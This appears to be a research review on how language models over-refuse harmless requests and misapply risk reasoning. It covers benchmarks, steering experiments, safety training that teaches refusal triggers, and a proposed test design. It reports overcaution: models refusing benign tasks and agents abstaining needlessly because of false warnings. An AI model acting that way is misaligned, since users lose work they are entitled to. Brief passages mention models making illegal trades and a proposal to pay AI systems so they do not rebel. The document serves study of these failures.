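Models have improved greatly on the original test, XSTest. In August 2026, Jordan gave six commercial models thousands of requests from public benchmarks (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The table shows how often the models refused requests labelled harmless in the benchmarks. PHTest, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and larger than XSTest.

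| Model | XSTest | PHTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 2.3% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 2.8% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Hardly any of these models would now refuse to explain how to kill a process. They still refuse many requests in the harder sets, but those sets consist of requests that are likely to trigger refusals, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user meets a needless refusal. Some of the labels may also be debatable.

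The table counts only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Some companies also run a separate filter that can stop a request before the model finishes answering. For Claude Opus 5, this filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, almost three times as many as the model refused. A user would see a refusal in both cases, but only the model's own refusals can show how it interpreted the wording.

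Downloadable models vary just as widely. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, wrote 340 safe requests for a benchmark called XSB. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them, Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but its table lists that as the rate for role-play requests alone.) None of the models refused any request for a definition, including one about the chemical composition of the nerve gas sarin. But DeepSeek-Coder fully or partly refused 80% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number.

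Low over-refusal came at a price here too. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 81.3% of the unsafe requests in XSB, compared with about 91% for Qwen2-VL.

A second benchmark, MS-XSB, tests whether models remember a harmless context during a conversation. Each of its 30 scenarios has 20 questions. In one, a user is learning German and wants sentences translated, including "How can I buy weapons on the dark web?" DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with about 70% of the first five questions in each scenario and 56% of all 20. For Qwen2-VL, the rate fell from just under 40% to 27%.

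These refusals are harder to call mistakes. The researchers supplied the scenario with the first question, but after that the model received only the new question and up to four of its own previous replies. If those replies had strayed from the translation exercise, the question about weapons would look like a real request. Yuan and colleagues say that many of the questions are unsafe outside their scenarios. A model that refuses one may have lost track of the context, but it may also be responding sensibly to the text it was given.

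### Is a warning a reason to be careful?

The strongest objection to calling these reactions errors is that a warning is evidence of danger. People write warnings because some things are dangerous, and the writer of a warning usually knows more about the agent's surroundings than the agent does. On this view, a careful agent should become more cautious when it reads a warning, and a model that ignored warnings would be worse than one that sometimes stopped for no reason.

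How much a warning should count depends on how often warnings appear when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 20 of an organisation's 1,000 files are under a genuine hold. A hold notice appears on 18 of those 20, and by mistake on 49 of the other 980. An agent that finds a notice should put the chance of a real hold at 18 out of 67, or 27%, up from 2% for files in general, which is easily enough to justify checking. If the notice is instead boilerplate that appears on 588 of the 980 unrestricted files, the chance is only 18 out of 606, or 3%, so the notice is almost no evidence of a hold.

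By the same calculation, a warning should have no effect when other facts rule out the hazard. If they establish that none of the files is under a hold, the chance is zero with or without a notice. Judging whether a model is too cautious therefore requires checking whether the available facts rule out the hazard.

In a request to kill a computer process, "kill" has a clear technical meaning, and no missing fact about the user could turn it into a request to kill a person. "Beat" is just as clear in a request for help beating a partner at checkers, which Llama 2 refused. A general instruction to put safety first doesn't change this, because it gives the model no new information about the request. Refusing in such cases is an error even if the only goal is to prevent harm.

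Xiao's false warnings are a less clear case. The agent had good reasons to go ahead, since the official records contradicted the warnings and the warnings included a statement that nobody had verified them. But records can be out of date, and a report sent by mistake may be impossible to recall. Asking the user to confirm might take a few minutes and prevent a serious leak. The benchmark counts requests for clarification as abstention, so the 44 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash stopped may include questions that an employer would welcome. Stopping was needless because the agent could have settled the matter by reading the records, though it was not absurd to be concerned.

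Xiao also tested whether agents can weigh a warning against the records. In 15 document-analysis tasks, the agents were told to look for confirmation before letting an unverified warning stop them. When the records contradicted the warning, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, and GPT-5.4 abstained in 27% of tasks. When the records confirmed it, all three correctly abstained in at least 93%. The agents treated the warning as evidence and changed their decision when they had better evidence. They distinguished less well between the two cases in the 16 publishing tasks, especially GPT-5.4, which abstained in 62% of tasks when the records contradicted the warning and 69% when they confirmed it.

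The caution-first instruction had discouraged this kind of weighing. With its ordinary instructions, Gemini 3 Flash completed all of the same 15 document tasks despite the false warning, but it completed only 13% when told to put caution first. The warning and the records were the same in both conditions. The objection can justify paying attention to the warning, but not giving the records so little weight.

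A study by Liu and colleagues gives a reason not to make agents less cautious in general. They tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one version that the agent should carry out and another in which a single change, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a failed tool, made it wrong to continue. On average, the agents correctly carried out 80.6% of the tasks in the first group but correctly abstained from only 59.1% of those in the second. The remaining 19.4% of the first group includes ordinary failures, so the rate of needless abstention was lower than that. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

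When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop happened after a tool had shown the agent the problem. The agents were no more careful when an action would change something, such as sending an email, than when they only had to write a report. Telling agents to disregard warnings would probably make these failures worse.

The same test works for money, as in a choice between $23 and $24. If both payments are guaranteed, a general warning that payments may fail gives no reason to take the $23. Even without a guarantee, the warning doesn't favour the $23 if both payments are equally likely to fail, because the $24 pays a dollar more when it succeeds. The $23 could be the careful choice only if the warning applied more strongly to the $24.

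## Risk inside the model and the effect of training

A language model turns each piece of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier pieces. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the last piece into probabilities for the next piece of text. For the word "risk" in a prompt to make a model take a guaranteed $23 over a guaranteed $24, it would have to change the activations where the answer begins so that "$23", or a cautious opening such as "The safer choice", becomes more likely.

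A search found no study that traces the whole path from a risk word in the prompt to a wrong choice on a risk-free task. Researchers have tested parts of it, using gambles and requests that a model might refuse.

### Steering a model's attitude to risk

Steering changes a model's activations directly while it is running. Researchers first find a pattern of numbers that seems to represent something, such as willingness to gamble, and then add a multiple of it:

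new activations = old activations + c × pattern

Reversing the sign of c pushes the model the opposite way. Researchers also call the pattern a direction. If the model's choices change when only c changes, the pattern caused the change. A pattern that tends to appear alongside cautious choices might have no influence on them.

Researchers can find such a pattern by comparing how a model represents different words. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) listed 20 risk words, including "danger", "loss", "gamble" and "probability", and 19 safe words, including "certainty", "gain", "guarantee" and "caution". (This Zhu is not the one who worked on the auction experiments.) They recorded how Google's Gemma-2-9B represented the words and used the average difference between the representations of the two lists as a steering pattern. The lists mix the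 two senses of risk, since "hazard" suggests harm but "probability" does not.

The researchers derived two other patterns from Gemma's judgements of gambles. In the first procedure, Gemma chose between two gambles with possible prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The chosen gamble stayed, a random new one replaced the other, and Gemma chose again, for 3,000 choices in all. Gambles that Gemma kept choosing counted as attractive. The researchers then looked for the activations that best predicted how attractive a gamble was. The second procedure used the price Gemma offered for each gamble instead of Gemma's choices.

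The test had four choices, such as one between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Both patterns based on judgements made Gemma more willing to gamble when c was positive and less willing when it was negative. The pattern based on words had little effect. The difference between risk words and safe words inside the model is therefore not what changes its choices, although an average over isolated words may miss the effect of a risk word in a full sentence.

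The word pattern had more influence on judgements of danger. Gemma rated 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam, from 1 ("not at all" risky) to 7. When the researchers steered towards caution, the word pattern worked better than the pattern based on prices, but not as well as the one based on choices. The layers where steering changed ratings most also came earlier than those where it changed choices most. A risk word might therefore make a model describe a situation as dangerous without changing which option it picks. Similarly, in the auctions, a prompt about worst cases filled the plans with worst-case language but hardly changed the bids.

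All four test choices included a real gamble, and Zhu and colleagues picked the layers that had the largest effect on those same choices. Their results are good evidence that a pattern inside the model can change its attitude to real risk. They do not show that ordinary prompts activate the pattern, or that it could make the model see a guaranteed payment as uncertain.

### Fear in the prompt and fear in the activations

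Emotional language is another possible source of caution. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a model act afraid. One was a prompt telling it to simulate fear, and the other added a pattern associated with fear to its activations. Most of the results come from Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model that reasoned before answering.

With no emotion added, the model took a gamble almost exactly when its expected value exceeded the sure payment. With fear in the prompt, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble was, and even mild wording had this effect. Anger in the prompt made it gamble more, including when the sure payment was worth more. Injected fear also made the model more cautious, but the model still gambled more often as the gamble improved. Injecting emotions had smaller and less reliable effects than putting them in the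 prompt.

The model's written reasoning suggests why the two methods differ. After an emotional prompt, it reasoned calmly about the emotion it was supposed to show. In the paper's illustration, the model concludes that the gamble is better but declines it because the user wants it to show fear. Injected emotion made the tone of the reasoning itself emotional. Prompted fear may therefore be closer to following an instruction, like the one to be risk-averse in the auction experiments, than to misjudging a gamble.

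To describe the choices, Tak and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which a chance p of winning G dollars has the value w(p) × G^ρ, where

w(p) = exp[−β × (−ln p)^α]

Prompted fear lowered the weight w(p) so much that even a likely prize counted for little. But when p is 1, ln p is zero, so w(p) is 1 for any β and any positive α. The formula therefore gives a guaranteed payment full weight even under fear, and fear should not change a choice between a guaranteed $23 and a guaranteed $24 unless the model treats one of them as a gamble. The formula cannot rule out other errors, because the experiment behind it did not include a choice between two guaranteed payments.

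Emotions did cause some choices that would be mistakes under any attitude to risk. Both methods made the model follow basic rules of consistent choice somewhat less often, and stronger emotions had a larger effect. One of these rules is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

### How strongly each word pushes towards refusal

Researchers know much more about how wording changes a model's behaviour when risk means harm. Zhang and colleagues, who found that replacing one word with a synonym could prevent a needless refusal, also studied what such words do inside eight downloadable models. They added a harm word such as "bomb" to the end of a prompt, then replaced it with a neutral word such as "garden", and compared the model's activations just before the reply. For each model, they averaged the differences across 24 pairs of words and 96 prompts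 to find a direction in its activations associated with refusal.

Steering confirmed that the direction affects refusals. When the researchers added a harm word to harmful requests that the models often answered, the models refused more often. Subtracting 1.5 times the average difference then removed between 41% and 92% of the increase, depending on the model. Random directions of the same size changed refusal rates by at most two percentage points. Adding half the average difference also raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate on 256 harmless prompts by 5.8 percentage points.

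The researchers then used the direction to score 71,583 words. They added each word to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse and measured how far the word moved the model's activations towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, while "poetic" and "whimsical" were among the lowest. The scores depended on the surrounding text. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words on these prompts, but only 70% on harmless prompts that the model normally answers.

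When the researchers added the ten highest-scoring words on that second set to 20 further harmless prompts, refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words. However, in almost 99% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A slur or the name of a sexual crime can change what a request appears to mean, so some of these refusals may have been sensible. The synonym experiment is better evidence of oversensitivity because the meaning of the request stayed the same.

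People are poor at guessing which words will make a model refuse less often. The researchers chose 24 words they expected to have this effect, including educational, professional and fictional terms. None of the six groups of words reliably did, and words about containment raised refusals by 7.5 points.

In Qwen3.5-4B, activations at the harm word barely predicted whether the model would refuse. The predictive signal appeared at the end of the prompt, and later layers produced most of it. The model seems to encode the word first and convert it into a tendency to refuse later. A risk word could affect a choice between payments in the same way, but these experiments measured only refusals.

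### Refusals learned from harmless phrases

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates this sensitivity. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse and examined what the models learned. Developers commonly teach refusal by showing a model harmful requests paired with refusals. A request for help with a fake testimonial video is harmful, but it also contains harmless phrases, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Training can link these phrases to refusal too, and Xue and colleagues call them refusal triggers.

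To test this, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful parts of the training requests. For example, instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for opening one legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 without its usual safeguards refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers, it refused 71% of the rewritten requests, and 45% of those that differed most from the originals.

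This is causal evidence that the training made the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers also found that the harmless requests a model refused had activations closer to the triggers', but that is only a correlation. Their proposed remedy is better evidence for the explanation. They replaced the ordinary harmless examples in the training data with the rewritten requests, each paired with a helpful answer, and tested the models on school maths problems and database code.

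| Model and training method | Task | Refused before training | Refused after training with ordinary examples | Refused after training with rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, copying example answers | Maths | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Llama 3, copying example answers | Database code | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, copying example answers | Maths | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, copying example answers | Database code | 0% | 74% | 1% |
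| Llama 2, copying refusals with a friendly opening | Maths | 0% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 2, copying refusals with a friendly opening | Database code | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama 3, rewards for acceptable answers | Maths | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, rewards for acceptable answers | Database code | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The maths problems come closest to a test of risk-free tasks. They have one correct answer and involve no danger, yet training about harm made some models refuse them. Xue and colleagues point to words such as "inject" and "drop", which are normal in database code but can sound dangerous elsewhere. Such words cannot explain refusals of school maths, so the models must have learned something broader than a list of alarming words.

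These cases are extreme and provide little evidence of how often a commercial model would refuse to answer a maths question. Two of the three models had no safeguards before training, and the reward-based method caused no maths refusals. Refusing to answer is also different from choosing the smaller of two payments. The remedy also made Llama 3 somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests.

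### Alignment training and caution about money

Safety training might also make a model more cautious about money. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested this with 50 models and five measures of risk preference. In one, the model chose how much of $10 to bet on a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar bet earns $0.155 on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 × 1), so a risk-neutral model would bet all $10.

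Models that ranked as safer in a published ranking tended to be more risk-averse, but the ranking accounted for only about 8% to 9% of the variation in the two measures that the paper discusses in detail. The models also differed in size and training data, which could have affected both their safety and their choices.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave five models further training on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Mistral-7B's average bet then fell from $5.65 to $1.05. With $100 available, it fell from $58.75 to zero. Training on the helpful or honest examples alone also made Mistral describe itself as risk-averse in every answer, although these examples did not contain the word "risk". The shift therefore does not depend on the model learning to link that word with caution.

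It is less clear that the ethical content of the examples caused the change, because Ouyang and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on 178 neutral examples. The training may also have made Mistral less responsive to instructions. The version trained on all three kinds of example bet nothing even when told to love risk, which the researchers interpret as lasting risk aversion. But in an investment task scored from 0 to 10, it invested 3.92 when told to love risk, 3.43 when told to be neutral and 3.61 when told to avoid risk. A cautious investor who understood the instructions should have invested least when told to avoid risk.

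The researchers estimate that a 10% improvement in ethics scores reduces willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%. The estimate comes from only five models, and GPT-4o, which already had high ethics scores, hardly changed. Most scores on intelligence tests also moved only a few points. Those tests can detect general damage to a model, but they would not reveal a new preference for payments that sound safe.

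In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared models from different stages of training. A pre-trained model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests. The researchers gave the models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance with a neutral, an aggressive or a cautious prompt. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

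| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pre-trained | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 |

With the neutral prompt, the instruction-tuned models scored only slightly lower than the pre-trained ones, but their scores varied more with the prompt's wording. The gap between the aggressive and cautious prompts grew from about 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Learning to follow instructions may therefore make a model more sensitive to cautious language. That sensitivity is useful when the user wants caution about a real investment, but it could be a problem if the same language appears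 in a task without risk.

The study also aims to identify the effect of preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Its models are not well suited to this because Meta had already used preference training on its instruction-tuned Llama. Comparing that model with the pre-trained version therefore cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning.

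### Models trained to be risk-averse

Some researchers want to make models risk-averse on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying AI systems for their work, so that a system with harmful goals would have something to lose by rebelling. A risk-neutral system might demand an enormous payment, because even a small chance of seizing vast resources would have a high expected value. A sufficiently risk-averse system would accept a modest payment rather than take that chance.

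"Risk-averse" training can also refer to the risk of harmful replies. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid rare but severely harmful ones and let users adjust how strongly the models avoid them.

Training a model to be cautious about resources can also make it cautious in situations very different from the training examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with low stakes and tested it on gambles with astronomically high ones. The model went from choosing a safe, cooperative option in 2% of cases to about 70% with the best methods, and 39% with steering. The gambles all involved real risk, but an effect this broad is a good reason to check whether these methods also change decisions that involve none.

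Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, looked for side effects more widely. They wrote descriptions of a cautious character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They then trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to answer as if the description were always in the prompt. The descriptions included a precise target, the utility function

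u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

With this function, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38. Like any utility function that rises with money, it still ranks a guaranteed $24 above a guaranteed $23. If a model chose the $23, the training would have taught it something other than the intended risk aversion.

There are signs that it sometimes did. Gemma-4-31B answered without calculating and was too cautious on every gamble in a set where the target character would be nearly indifferent. In the Gemma models, the caution also spread to decisions about a user's money, though less strongly than to decisions about computing time. This may be unwelcome, since users' attitudes to risk may differ from the one given to the model. Scores on a broad test of knowledge changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, so a standard test of ability would not have revealed either effect.

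The most relevant side effect of the training is that all four models became more inclined to prefer sooner rewards. Risk aversion does not require impatience, since waiting for a guaranteed payment adds no uncertainty and the target utility function has no penalty for delay. The training may therefore have taught the models to favour whatever seems safer, even when the outcomes are certain. Or they may have inferred a risk that the later reward would never arrive, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did when it turned down $105 in a month.

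Ouyang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Dhoot and colleagues looked for effects beyond their training examples, but none reports offering a model two guaranteed payments on the same date. That choice would rule out delay as a reason for doubt. If the newly trained models took the smaller payment more often than the originals, the training would have caused the extra errors, though not necessarily by making the models see a risk.

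## How to measure misapplied risk reasoning

To show that wording causes misapplied risk reasoning, a researcher has to change the wording of a risk-free task, then make the same change to a real gamble and compare the effects. Existing experiments on models do only part of this. The auction experiments added cautious wording, but the payoffs still depended on chance. Zheng's test on GPT-4o used sure payments, but it compared payment rules rather than wordings. A new test could combine cautious wording with sure payments.

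### Four versions of one choice

The model chooses between $23 and a bag of 100 tickets, of which 80 show $30 and 20 show $0. In the risk-free version, the bag pays the average of all its tickets, which is always $24. In the risky version, it pays the amount on one randomly chosen ticket, which gives an 80% chance of $30. The two descriptions are otherwise identical.

Each of the two tasks has a neutral wording and a risk wording, which makes four versions. The risk wording might add "Think about danger, loss and uncertainty before you choose", and the neutral wording "Think about each of the two options before you choose". The neutral wording needs an added sentence too because any extra sentence might affect the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues used irrelevant additions such as "It is a Tuesday" for this purpose. The word lists in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* could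 supply more risk words, but a researcher should test words for harm separately from words for uncertain payoffs.

The added sentence must not contain new facts that could justify caution, such as "Payments like these sometimes fail". All four versions should state that the payer will hand over the full amount today.

A test needs many such items, with different amounts, settings and phrasing. The plain sum should be $1 below the bag's average in half of them and $1 above it in the other half, and it should be the first option in half of each group. Each item should keep the same numbers and option order in all four versions, so that the researcher can compare answers item by item. The paraphrases could follow those of Mikaelson and colleagues, a useful model. Most of their 37 rewrites changed a single feature of the prompt, such as its layout, its tone or the way it expressed probabilities.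 One described the sure option as a "100% chance of receiving 10 Tokens", which puts a guaranteed payment in the language of lotteries.

### Recognition, choice and explanation

The researcher records whether the model says the bag's payment could vary, whether it takes the smaller sure payment, and whether it cites risk, safety or uncertainty in its explanation.

These measures can give different results. A model may describe the payment as fixed and still cite safety, or it may choose a plain $25 "to be safe" and get the larger payment through bad reasoning.

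The question of whether the payment could vary is best asked in separate runs of the same prompt. If it comes before the choice, it may prevent the error, as filling in payment tables did for people. If it comes afterwards, the model may adjust its answer to fit the choice it has already made. With separate runs, however, researchers can link recognition to choice only for an item as a whole, not for a single answer.

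Explanations need careful coding, because a search for the word "risk" would also count "there is no risk here". Mikaelson and colleagues had two language models code the explanations in their study without showing them which model had written each one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.66 and 0.95 for the codes they used. They dropped one further question, whether a reply had deliberately set the story aside, because kappa was only 0.22. Judges may find it equally hard to tell whether a remark about safety was the reason for a choice or was only added to the explanation.

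### The main quantity and the risky twin

Let S be the share of answers that choose the plain sum, the option that looks safe. The main quantity is the effect of risk wording in the risk-free task:

effect = S(risk-free task, risk wording) − S(risk-free task, neutral wording)

In the risk-free task, a model that always takes the larger payment has S = 50% under both wordings, so its effect is zero.

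Comparing the risk-free task with its risky twin helps interpret the result. If the risk wording makes the model more cautious in the twin but changes nothing in the risk-free task, the model is responding to the wording only when there is risk. If the wording changes nothing in either task, it may have been too weak. If the effect is about equally large in both, the model is treating the guaranteed payment much as it treats a gamble.

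The twin prompt is useful only if the change in wording could change the model's choice. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most leading models switch abruptly from the gamble to the sure amount as that amount rises. A model that chooses any sure amount above $15 over the gamble will take $23 under either wording. The test should therefore include some sure amounts close to the model's switching point.

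### A worked example with invented counts

The following counts are invented. A model answers 200 items once in each of the four versions.

| Version | Chose plain sum, $1 below the average | Chose plain sum, $1 above the average | Share choosing plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free, neutral wording | 8 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 52% |
| Risk-free, risk wording | 26 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 62% |
| Risky twin, neutral wording | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 65% |
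| Risky twin, risk wording | 76 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 80% |

The effect is 62% − 52% = 10 percentage points in the risk-free task and 15 points in the twin. The model distinguishes the two tasks, since it takes the plain sum less often when nothing is uncertain, but the risk wording still affects its choices in the risk-free task, where it should have no influence.

To check whether chance could explain the 10 points, the researcher can use McNemar's test, which compares the two answers to each item. Suppose that 24 items switched to the plain sum under risk wording, 4 switched away from it, and 172 stayed the same. The unchanged items carry no information about a difference. If wording had no effect, each of the 28 switches would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 is

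p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + C(28,2) + C(28,3) + C(28,4)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.0002

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 28. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 52% with 62% would give a p of about 0.04. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compared prompts for sorting documents, calls an unpaired test of such data both invalid and less powerful.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 5 to 15 points, so even 200 items give only a rough estimate. With 20 items and the same rates, only two or three would switch to the plain sum. Even five switches, all in the same direction, would give a p-value of 0.06 on the exact McNemar test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too conservative and favour the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed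 result and gives 0.03 for the same five switches.

Repeating 20 items ten times each produces 200 answers, but this is not equivalent to testing 200 items, because answers to the same item tend to resemble each other. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treating these answers as independent makes results look more precise than they are. The library instead resamples whole items, together with all their answers, to estimate the error. Repeated runs still help identify items whose answers change with the wording.

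### When bad arithmetic looks like caution

Suppose that risk wording distracts a second invented model, so that it makes more random slips. Its errors rise from 8 to 26 when the plain sum is smaller and from 4 to 22 when it is larger. A researcher who used only items with a smaller plain sum would see a rise of 18 points and might take it for caution. In the full set, the model chooses the plain sum 26 + 78 = 104 times under risk wording, or 52%, exactly as it did under neutral wording. In general,

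S = 50% + ½ × (error rate when the plain sum is smaller − error rate when it is larger)

so slips that are equally common in both halves cancel out.

Calculation errors do not cancel out if they all go in one direction. If risk wording leads a model to underestimate the bag's average, the model will choose the plain sum more often in both halves, just as a cautious model would. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs the average that the model calculated for each bag. Suppose that in 15 of the 24 items that switched to the plain sum, the model had calculated an average below the plain sum. Without those items, nine switches towards the plain sum remain against four away from it, and p rises to 0.27, so the apparent effect of risk wording could be due to chance.

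The researcher should read the model's working before setting such items aside. A model might reach $22 by adding up the tickets wrongly or by taking $2 off "for risk", and the second is misapplied risk reasoning.

Arithmetic errors may be a minor problem with current models. In the gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues studied, miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except for the GLM models, where it reached 11%. However, their procedure for excluding data would not suit a risk-free test. They discarded sets of answers in which a model chose an obviously worse option, because this suggested it had failed to do the task. That makes sense when estimating an attitude to risk, but in a risk-free test those answers are the evidence of misapplied risk reasoning.

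### Changes that choices do not show

A count of choices can miss a large change in how strongly a model favours an option. TypeSafe AI's Jev is a decision model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) offered Jev a certain outcome or a gamble with the same expected value, so this experiment involved real risk. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 97% of 500 runs with loss wording. But loss wording raised the average probability Jev gave the gamble by 34.31 percentage points.

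Jev always returns the option with the highest probability, so its choice cannot change until that probability falls below 50%. The confidence scores imply that the certain option's probability fell from about 95% to about 60%. Had that option been slightly less attractive, Jev might have chosen the other one. Such shifts also matter to software that uses the probabilities directly. Imperatrice and colleagues point out that a program set to act automatically above 80% would do so at 83% but not at 77%, even though the preferred option is the same.

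Researchers can often read similar probabilities from downloadable models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the model answers with a single letter, and the researchers read the scores it gives to A and B. At temperature τ, the scores u determine the odds:

P(A) / P(B) = exp[(u(A) − u(B)) / τ]

If risk wording reduces the gap between the two options' scores from 3 to 1, A still has the higher score. At a temperature of 1, A's share of the choices between the two falls from 95% to 73%, but at a temperature near zero the model still chooses A almost every time. This method measures the model's immediate answer, so it may not predict what the model chooses after reasoning.

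The Jev study also shows why measuring a probability shift in one scenario is not enough. In a rewritten version of the problem, loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 10.67 points instead of raising it. Both averages came from hundreds of runs, so the reversal is not just noise. The wording's effect depended on the scenario, so a researcher who tested only one would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

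### Cautious answers with other causes

A cautious-looking answer may not come from caution at all. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value is infinite:

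½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

People nevertheless offer only small sums to play. Most of the models did too, with a median bid of $10 at a temperature of 0.7.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduced its expected value to $21. Nobody can win more in this version than in the original, so a cautious player should not pay more for it. Yet 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value. Since the median bid for the original game was $10, this implies that at least 11 models offered about twice as much for the worse game, which no attitude to risk can justify. The models may have calculated the expected value when it was finite and otherwise given a figure that sounded reasonable.

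Huang and colleagues conclude that human-like bids are not evidence of human-like reasons. They took their standard for human behaviour from earlier research instead of testing people on the same prompts, but the contradiction between the two bids doesn't depend on that standard.

The same approach would strengthen a risk-free test. A bag with 40 tickets of $60 and 60 of $0 also averages $24, but would be a much riskier gamble than the original bag. A cautious model that mistakes the bag for a gamble should take the plain $23 more often when the ticket values are more spread out. If the model is only avoiding a calculation, the change should make little difference, because both averages are about equally hard to calculate.

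### Why one wording is not enough

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, wrote 36 variations of a published scenario in which a model manages a struggling firm's investments and receives an illegal tip about a merger. The variations changed names, formatting, phrasing or the whole text but kept the dilemma. They ran each one 300 times on seven models. The scenario tests willingness to break the law rather than mistakes about risk, but the results show how badly a single prompt can represent a task.

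The GPT and Claude models always refused to trade on the tip. For three of the other four, the share of runs with a trade ranged from 0% under some variations to a high of between 70% and 88%, depending on the model. Changing only the firm's name raised Llama 3.3's rate from 43% to 88%. With 300 runs, the margin of error for one wording is at most about 6 points, so each figure was precise for its own prompt, but the large differences between wordings made it a poor estimate for the scenario in general. In all four models that traded, the published wording produced more illegal trades than the average variation.

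One possible reason is that the published prompt was in the models' training text. The follow-up, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, reports that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 refused most equivalent prompts but failed on the published one and close copies of it, with Llama 3.3 breaking the rule about 85% of the time. That pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the original wording may contain cues that the variations removed.

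Familiarity can also make a model look better than it is. In another of Jev's tasks, the right answer was that a person is at least as likely to have a certain job as to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 runs of the famous version but in none of the 500 runs of an edited version. A model that correctly answers a well-known deterministic mirror might also fail on a new one. Researchers should write new items and keep some unpublished.

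### Option order and refusals

Averaging over both orders can hide how much the order matters. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to choose between eliminating one hazard completely and preventing more harm overall at the same cost. Jev chose the option that prevented more harm in 99.6% of runs when it came second, but in only 65.6% when it came first. The average, 82.6%, is 17 points away from both rates. The researcher should report the effect of risk wording separately for each order, because the wording might matter only when the plain sum comes first.

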